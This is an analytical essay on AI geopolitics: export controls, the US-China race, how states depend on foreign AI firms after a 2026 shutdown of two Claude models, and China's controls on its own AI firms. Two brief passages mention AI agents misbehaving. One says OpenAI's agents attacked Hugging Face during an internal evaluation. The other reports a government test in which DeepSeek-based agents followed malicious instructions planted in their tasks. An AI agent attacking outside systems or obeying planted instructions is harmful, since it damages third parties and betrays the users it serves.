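Amodei wants to slow American AI and keep China behind. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his plan includes restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. In 2025, responding to DeepSeek's success, he argued that export controls keep democracies at the forefront of AI, and Anthropic partly credits the controls for democracies' lead in computing power. The argument is that if American firms are well ahead, they can slow down to work on safety and still stay ahead.

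David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, took the opposite view. He put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that the lead in computing power matters more than the lead in months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so the laboratory's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. An American laboratory could therefore slow down for a while and still catch up later.

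The same estimate, which gives the United States nine units of computing power for each one of China's, implies a large American reserve for running models. If China used half a unit for research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American laboratories each matched China's research effort, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1. The starting figure is also uncertain, since 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1.

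Slowing American AI firms may also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models through distillation, published research and proven methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. If such methods are worth six months of progress and American firms release each new model six months later, Chinese firms lose about six months of newer models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar argument for domestic regulation.

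ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. Holding back releases would reduce the lead less but also do less for safety, because models keep improving inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so delaying public release would not have prevented the attack.

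The main weakness in the argument is that a national lead over China does not protect a company from its domestic rivals. Anthropic's closest rivals are American and can buy the same chips. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI could pass it long before any Chinese firm did, and Anthropic's own policy would then no longer require it to wait. Export controls can give the United States time, but only shared domestic rules would let its companies use that time for caution. In September the president declined to slow the companies down, and the voluntary accord he signed later that month did not limit their pace.

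### Whether export controls deepen the race

Critics of the controls think they make an agreement with China harder to reach. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, gave part of the answer when it called the September proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers".

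The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of the AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players weigh the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the chance that the prize does not exist. Depending on these values, both pause, both race, both would pause if they could trust each other, or the leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up. The newspaper's columnist places Amodei's plan in the last case. In the model, the player behind stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have this effect.

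The model treats each country as a single player and cannot establish how Beijing would behave. A chip shortage could still limit how fast China sprints, even if China wanted to sprint just as much. But the result suggests that sharing evidence of accidents may do more to help reach an agreement than another round of export controls.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States should use trade restrictions as leverage, threatening to throttle China's AI to obtain limits on both sides. He also argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The threat works only if Washington would hold back or lift the restrictions once China agreed. Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line on export controls", which protects the American lead but gives Beijing less reason to sign.

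Export controls have not ruled out all cooperation. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the chip restrictions still in force. A joint limit on the pace of AI development would be far harder, because each side would have to check the other's compliance. Satellites could count missiles to verify Cold War arms treaties, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one answering users' questions when seen from outside. Counting chips is easier than measuring progress, so a workable agreement would probably have to limit hardware on both sides, whereas the present controls limit only China's.

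## Technology sovereignty: states that depend on foreign AI firms

Most governments have no domestic frontier AI firm to restrain or speed up. They buy from American companies, run open-weight models that often come from China, or fund a domestic developer that is usually some way behind. Each choice leaves part of the system under another country's control. The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline showed how quickly that control can cut off access.

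### Five layers, and who can cut them off

An AI service needs chips, a data centre with electricity, a company to operate the servers, a model, and data. The courts of at least one country can order someone to hand over that data. A state can control one of these layers without controlling the others. France controls more of them than almost any country outside the United States and China. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that after the June shutdown Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister running for president, listed France's strengths as nuclear power, good engineers, the model developer Mistral, and cloud companies such as OVHcloud and Scaleway.

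| Layer | What France controls | Who could cut off the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Almost nothing among the most advanced | The US government, by requiring and refusing licences; Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them |
| Data centres and power | Sites, permits and mostly nuclear electricity | Foreign investors, by withholding money for new sites |
| Cloud operator | OVHcloud, Scaleway and smaller firms | For customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, those companies or the US government |
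| Model | Mistral's models | For users of Claude or ChatGPT, the supplier or the US government |
| Data and jurisdiction | French and EU law apply to data held in France | Nobody can cut this off, but foreign courts can demand data from companies within their reach |

Some cutoffs take effect much faster than others. A supplier can withdraw a hosted model within hours, while moving to another cloud may take a large organisation months or years. If Washington blocked chip sales to France, installed chips would keep working and French data centres would fall behind only gradually. Retailleau's list is therefore more reassuring than it looks, because France's main weakness is in chips, where it would have the most time to react. But this helps only the French users who have chosen French suppliers.

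### What American law can reach

The US government can stop an American company from serving foreign customers, and it can obtain those customers' data. These two powers rest on different laws, though people often conflate them.

Export controls and sanctions give governments the power to stop a company's service. Both bind the company, so it makes little difference whether the servers are in Virginia or Frankfurt. In May 2025, after the United States had imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, news reports said that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product.

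The US government's power to obtain data comes partly from the CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that it did not extend to Ireland. Congress changed the law while the Supreme Court was considering the case. A provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether or not the data is in the United States.

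The US CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation in Europe. Officials need a warrant or another legal order, usually for particular accounts in a criminal case, and cannot simply browse a company's servers. A provider can ask a judge to cancel the order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU has been negotiating one for years, and its data protection law generally does not recognise foreign orders made outside a treaty, so a provider may have to break either American or EU law. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened. American intelligence agencies have also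 had powers under a separate surveillance law, which does not require individual warrants for foreigners abroad and is probably the greater worry for a government.

A customer can protect stored files by encrypting them with keys that the provider never sees. This works less well for AI, because the server must decrypt a document before a model can read it. Some newer chips process data in protected memory that the operator cannot easily inspect, but the customer then has to trust the chip's American designer.

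France has tried to deal with the problem by limiting foreign ownership. Its SecNumCloud certificate for sensitive cloud services limits non-European shareholders to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, obtained the certificate in December 2025 for a cloud that runs on Google's technology. American courts would find it much harder to get data from S3NS than from Google, but S3NS still needs Google's updates, which an export order could stop. European ownership also doesn't always protect data from foreign courts. In 2025 a court in Ontario ordered the French company OVHcloud to hand over data stored in Europe because it also does business in Canada.

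### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order of 12 June barred foreigners from two Claude models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A European customer would have lost access even if its data were kept in Europe. Being an ally would not have helped either. Das and Aryan (2026) point out in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that India had joined Anthropic's cyber defence programme, Project Glasswing, only weeks before the order.

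European politicians reacted within a day. According to Antena 3's round-up, taken from Euronews, Benjamin Haddad, the French minister for European affairs, argued that Europe could not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, demanded Fable 5 back and wanted the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed again why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

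In India, a senior official told Das and Aryan that the government would also seek to restore access through diplomacy. He expected the long-term damage to fall on Anthropic's revenue. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services company, had announced a deal for 50,000 Claude licences the week before. One security executive said banks and fintech companies had been designing automated tests around the models and would now take weeks instead of hours to fix flaws. Another, Pankit Desai of Sequretek, thought the loss of Fable 5 would hardly matter but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback.

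Desai's distinction is probably about right. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, but any pilot of Fable 5 can only just have begun. People were worried about a similar order cutting off a model that a health service had used for two years, which would do more harm than this one did.

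American customers also lost access to the models, but they could do more about it. One American company sued within two weeks, and the commitments that got the controls lifted were made to the US government, not to any foreign government.

Researchers in Europe agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. The Science Media Center, which gathers expert comments for journalists, published statements from several of them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Indian technology leaders suggested relying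 on smaller open models, and governments were already trying all three approaches.

### Backing a national firm

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's best-known developer of large models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a 44-megawatt data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. It aimed to have 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027.

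The French state supports Mistral mainly as a customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, on infrastructure under French control. Mistral has also worked since early 2025 with Helsing, a German maker of military software and drones. France therefore avoids the Pentagon's problem of a supplier that might refuse an update, at least while Mistral's models are good enough.

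The EU supports the industry more broadly. The Commission's plan of April 2025 set aside €20 billion to help build up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. It also called for a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In October 2025 the Commission published a scale, for use in its own purchases, that grades cloud services from no sovereignty to full sovereignty. Most of the chips for the gigafactories would have to come from Nvidia or another American designer.

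Having a national firm also affects how a state regulates. In late 2023 France, with Germany and Italy, resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and the French firm Mistral lobbied against them too. In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators settled the Act's main terms, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative.

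Money is the main problem. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, another researcher in the Science Media Center's collection, said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" in two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power. Matthias Hein, also in Tübingen, thought Europe would need several providers. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European governments built up together. But an airliner design sells for decades, while a model is out of date within a year or so, so the governments would have to keep spending at the pace of the American companies.

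### Hosting an American firm

OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025 for governments that wanted to build on what it called "democratic AI rails", though the first partner, the United Arab Emirates, is not a democracy. The programme offers locally adapted versions of ChatGPT, domestic data storage, and help with local data centres.

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt data centre within a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati technology group G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres in return. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

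Soon after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Emirati government is replacing the single Stargate campus with smaller, hardened sites. But El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that an executive at a state-owned AI company claimed work on Stargate "never stopped", and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October. Both reports can be true if the first phase goes ahead as planned and only the rest moves. The first phase alone would have more than four times the power of Mistral's site near Paris.

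The Emirates have become a customer of OpenAI and may become a shareholder. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership to plan oil production with OpenAI's models, and that Abu Dhabi investment firms signed agreements that include AI for public administration. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds are discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. That round would be more than ten times what Mistral raised in 2025.

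Other Gulf states have their own arrangements for buying American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. A year later it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI). Only 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar must also accept rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor. The announcement doesn't specify which chips, and the choice matters because a B300 has more than three times the computing score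 of an H200.

Qatar and the Emirates therefore gain control of the land, the power and some of the chips. OpenAI or another American company still owns the model, and future chips depend on American approval. The hosts do have some leverage, because an American company with billions of dollars of servers in Abu Dhabi has a strong reason to oppose an order that would idle them.

Britain has achieved less so far. It signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, much like one it already had with Anthropic. In September OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced Stargate UK, with 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Britain has little leverage over a company that can build elsewhere, because its electricity is expensive and it offers little money.

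In Germany, under a plan from September 2025, civil servants would use OpenAI's models on 4,000 chips at Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. Delos would run the service on Microsoft's cloud technology, so the arrangement protects the data better than it protects continued access to the technology.

### Building on open weights

A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep it whatever the US or Chinese government does. A small state can also run one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, just enough to hold it. Serving millions of people takes many such servers, but far fewer than training the model.

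Singapore has kept down the cost of developing its own models by adapting foreign ones. In 2023 it put S$70 million into a programme for models that handle south-east Asian languages. The team built one early version on Meta's Llama, and in November 2025 it released another based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had already paid for the expensive training, and Singapore added the regional data.

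India funds its own AI models and also uses models built elsewhere. Its AI mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion, gives developers subsidised access to chips. Das and Aryan report that it produced four foundation models in early 2026. After the shutdown, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, objected to spending on that scale. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), he wanted Indian organisations to adopt smaller open models, "both Indian and Chinese", and thought the government had far better uses for tens of billions of dollars.

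Vembu's plan has two weaknesses. First, the developer may stop publishing its weights, leaving the buyer with an ageing model and no way to train its successor. Hein warned that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing weights. Second, the buyer may not be able to trust the model. A Chinese model may avoid subjects that Beijing forbids, and no inspection can rule out a hidden fault. In September 2025 the American testing body CAISI found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were far more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI belongs to a government that wants countries to buy American, but others can repeat the test because the weights are public.

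| | Money | Capacity | Progress | Still under foreign control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Mistral | €1.7 billion raised in 2025, $830 million borrowed in 2026 | 44 megawatts near Paris; goal of 200 in Europe by the end of 2027 | In use by the armed forces; behind the best American models | New chips |
| Emirates and OpenAI | About $30 billion for the campus | 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate, 5 for the campus | First 200 megawatts reportedly almost finished in October 2026 | Model, new chips |
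| Britain and OpenAI | No public sum for Stargate UK | 8,000 chips at first, perhaps 31,000 | Paused by OpenAI in April 2026 | Model, new chips |
| Singapore and open weights | S$70 million | Small enough to run on ordinary servers | Several models released | Later versions of the base model, new chips |

### The American export package

The United States would prefer other countries to buy the whole AI system from American companies, and President Trump ordered a programme for this in July 2025. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a group of companies to offer one package of hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications for particular uses such as health or defence.

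American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and American owners must normally hold at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in or controlled from a "country of concern" such as China, and the package may not include a Chinese open-weight model. In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" can supply the hardware or the model, but only for its home country. A package for France could therefore use Mistral's closed models, while one for Morocco could not. The Moroccan package could use Mistral's open-weight models if an American company deployed and supported them.

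Industry groups submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33, led by 19 companies that include Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American diplomats will present the 33 to foreign buyers as a "menu". The sellers may get faster export reviews and referrals for federal finance, but they are not guaranteed a licence. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the finance could include a scheme the US Export-Import Bank launched in May. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes a second route, open since 30 November, for companies that pursue a single deal and supply only the layers it needs.

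A buyer gets a working system from suppliers that Washington has vetted, and perhaps a loan. It gives up the option of using Chinese parts, which may be cheaper, and depends on American law at all five layers. William Kimmitt, an American trade official, was open about the programme's aim. The International Trade Administration quotes him as hoping that the world's AI infrastructure would be built on "American technology, standards, and values". The single-deal route is much better for a country that already has a cloud company or a model, because it can buy what it lacks and keep the rest.

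Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the programme from the American side. They want the administration to use it as economic statecraft, and worry that it will otherwise approve deals that companies would have made anyway. That worry is reasonable, since the companies chosen in November include Microsoft and IBM, which are already well known abroad.

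### Whether partial control is worth paying for

Critics of sovereignty policies think full independence is unachievable. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote that the largest European cloud operator had about 2 per cent of the EU market. He judged it too late to build rivals to the big American operators. Researchers who favour a complete European set of technologies, from chips to software, estimated that it would cost €300 billion over ten years. Much of any such budget for AI would still go to Nvidia, the American chipmaker.

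The other objection is that these rules are protectionist. A rule that favours local suppliers makes hospitals and tax offices pay more for worse tools, and companies that depend on such rules have less reason to improve. This objection is often right, but it also applies to the American programme, which has its own 51 per cent tests.

But few serious advocates want full independence. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, in another statement reported by The Decoder, argued that sovereignty means being able to use critical technology during a conflict, not making all of it. A country with a usable fallback loses less if a supplier cuts it off, so it has less to fear from a threat to do so.

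Suppose an American model saves a ministry €100 million a year and a domestic one would save €70 million. Losing the American model for a year would cost the ministry €100 million if it had no alternative, and €30 million if it could switch to the domestic one. If keeping the domestic model ready costs €20 million a year, it is worth the money as insurance only when the yearly chance of such a cutoff is above 29 per cent (20 divided by 70). Few people would put the chance that high for a close ally. The case for keeping it therefore depends on its value in ordinary years, when it helps the ministry bargain over price, data and notice of changes.

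Europe also has bargaining power in chipmaking equipment, because ASML is the only maker of the machines that TSMC needs for its best chips. Threatening to withhold them would be dangerous, since the resulting chip shortage would hurt Europe too, but Röttger's trade threats would need leverage of this kind behind them. Bargaining power takes time to work. The June order took effect the same evening, so only a fallback already in place would have helped.

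### What the deals ask of AI firms

A government that hosts an AI company usually wants data kept in the country, a model that suits its language and laws, and a say in who runs the servers. Some of this conflicts with the company's rules. OpenAI's usage policies forbid national security or intelligence uses that it has not reviewed and approved. The United Arab Emirates has imprisoned peaceful critics, including Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist whose phone was an early target of the Pegasus spyware. Using AI to plan oil wells doesn't conflict with OpenAI's policies, but "AI for public administration" could include both issuing parking permits and keeping files on dissidents. Whether OpenAI would notice a forbidden use depends on who operates the system and keeps the logs. Even if it noticed, it would have to confront a government that supplies its electricity and may own some of its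 shares.

Anthropic reportedly turned down Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek Gulf funds after all, because "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its financing round that September. A company that expects to need more money may be slower to enforce its usage policy, even though a minority investor cannot order it to change that policy.

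American conditions on these deals do little for the people under the host government. The security terms for Qatar protect chips and computing power from diversion. The export programme's selection criteria cover American policy goals, national security and cybersecurity, but do not mention human rights in the buyer's country. A company may still refuse a customer, but if American diplomats introduced them, refusing would disappoint the same department that licenses the company's exports.

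National firms have even less room to refuse government demands. Mistral depends on France for contracts and on the EU for a market that favours European suppliers, so a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon would threaten its main advantage over its American rivals. Once a government has a copy of an open-weight model, the developer can no longer withhold it.

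## How China binds its own AI firms

Mistral needs the French state's goodwill, but its engineers can travel freely and nobody tells it to avoid Nvidia chips. Leading Chinese AI firms have less freedom over both travel and chips. Like the American government, China's government controls exports, buys AI for its armed forces and favours domestic suppliers. But it rarely publishes its reasons, and firms rarely challenge it in court, so much of the evidence comes from leaks, tenders and the firms' own technical papers.

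### Export controls on Chinese models

Since 2001 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has kept a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The July 2025 revision, MOFCOM's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, a field that China leads. China added algorithms to the list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This gave Beijing a say in any such sale, but companies could still export most AI without restriction. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, points out that existing controls on speech technology and AI interfaces cover only technologies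 designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages.

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
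- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or similar qualities.

The first test uses the same threshold as the abandoned American control on closed weights. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and the closest had used about a fifth as many operations. The second test matters more for now because four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had already exceeded it. Chinese laboratories often save computing power by building large models that use only a small fraction of their weights for any one task. A developer could avoid this test by stopping at 1.9 trillion weights. The top-ten test is harder to avoid but harder to apply, since rankings differ and MOFCOM has not chosen one.

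China would ban some exports outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists malicious-code generators able to attack critical systems, high-performance agents used in defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. A model trained on "important data", the next class down, would generally need an export licence even if the data itself never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide, describes an exemption if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets several other conditions.

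The treatment of a covered model would depend on how it reached the foreign customer.

| Route | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Generally not controlled |
| Servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | An export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Weights licensed to a foreign company | An export that needs a licence |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
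| Weights already published | Not controlled |

MOFCOM regards a model's weights as the technology and the use of a hosted model as a service. Lutnick took the opposite view of Fable 5 in June.

The new entries were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers they had already begun. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

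### Whether open weights suit the state

Open-weight releases have earned Chinese developers trust and users around the world, though they bring in less revenue than closed models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into that remark, because Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

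The same month, Reuters reported that MOFCOM had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, Straits Times, 2026). Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* observes that the government could already stop open releases, so its inaction suggests that officials did not think the danger great enough to act. Alibaba had kept its best model closed that spring, apparently for business reasons.

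The October proposal keeps open release as the default. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes the automatic licences as "immediate approval upon filing". But a developer would have to tell the ministry about a covered model before publishing it, and the ministry could later stop approving such releases automatically. Developers therefore have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect.

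### Rare earths

China's controls on minerals bind foreign firms more than its own, but they have helped Chinese AI firms get chips. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets and some electronics. Three months later US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China as part of negotiations over magnets.

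In October 2025 China extended the controls to foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, with case-by-case review for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. After Trump and Xi met, China suspended this extension for a year. It has continued to enforce the older controls, and in June 2026 MOFCOM (2026) issued new arrangements for handling the public's reports of violations involving strategic minerals.

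### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research on its own. Engineers at a Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, reportedly developed the early version. A Singapore company of the same name ran the product, and the headquarters and core team moved to Singapore in mid-2025. Manus had 105 staff in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco in December, according to Chambers. Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

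China stopped the Meta-Manus deal through its security review of foreign investment, which the state planning agency and MOFCOM lead jointly. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes a review with three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, the last of which officials may extend. They can clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. A foreign investor can have "control" without a majority of shares if it has enough influence over a company's staff, finances or technology.

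Chinese law covers foreign investment made "indirectly", which can include an American company buying a Singaporean one. Chambers infers that Chinese officials saw Manus as a single project that began in China, whichever company owned it, but the officials have not confirmed this. On 27 April 2026 they prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the announcement in one sentence. The law allows no appeal to a court.

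Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (Liu, *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*, 2026). Beijing could not seize shares in Singapore, but it had other means of pressure. It had reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, and about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue came from China, according to Meta's annual report. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It told some users it would delete the data they had generated since the takeover (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

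The order could not undo what Meta's engineers learned in those months, so it probably did more to deter other founders than to recover technology. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the decision who told the *Financial Times* much the same. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the authorities also investigated several other AI start-ups for possible export-control violations. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes how China's securities regulator is steering companies away from the offshore holding structures that foreign investors favour. The October registration rule covers any transfer of a technology's ownership or control to a foreign party, so a deal like Meta's would now have to be declared in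 advance. The policy may backfire, because an ambitious founder can avoid it by starting the company abroad.

### Limits on travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but seldom by the staff of private ones. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* adds that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank.

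By September the requirement extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who did not know how many people the curbs affect. The public rules are firmer evidence, and since 15 September they have let the authorities bar people they consider a danger to "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

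These limits weaken a firm's position in any disagreement with the state. Dario Amodei could refuse Hegseth's terms without fearing for his passport.

### Pressure to buy domestic chips

Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips well before it held up the H200 in 2026. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Neither step involved a published ban, so the companies had no formal rule to challenge and could not be sure how long the policy would last.

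The government set stricter rules for projects it funded. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Sites less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

Private companies got cheap electricity instead. The *Financial Times* reported that some provinces had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips, and that these chips needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output. At half price, a company that used 50 per cent more power would still pay a quarter less than before, but the subsidy did not reduce the work of rewriting software for the domestic chips. Chinese chipmakers had 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI accelerators by 2026, according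 to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. American export controls also contributed to that share, so it cannot be credited to Beijing's policy alone.

### What it costs to train on Huawei chips

Huawei's own papers show that its Ascend chips can train large models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a model with 135 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend chips at more than half of their theoretical speed, which is a good result. Huawei's researchers reached 30 per cent of theoretical speed on about 6,000 chips when training a model with 718 billion weights that uses only some of them at a time. Most leading Chinese developers now build models that work this way.

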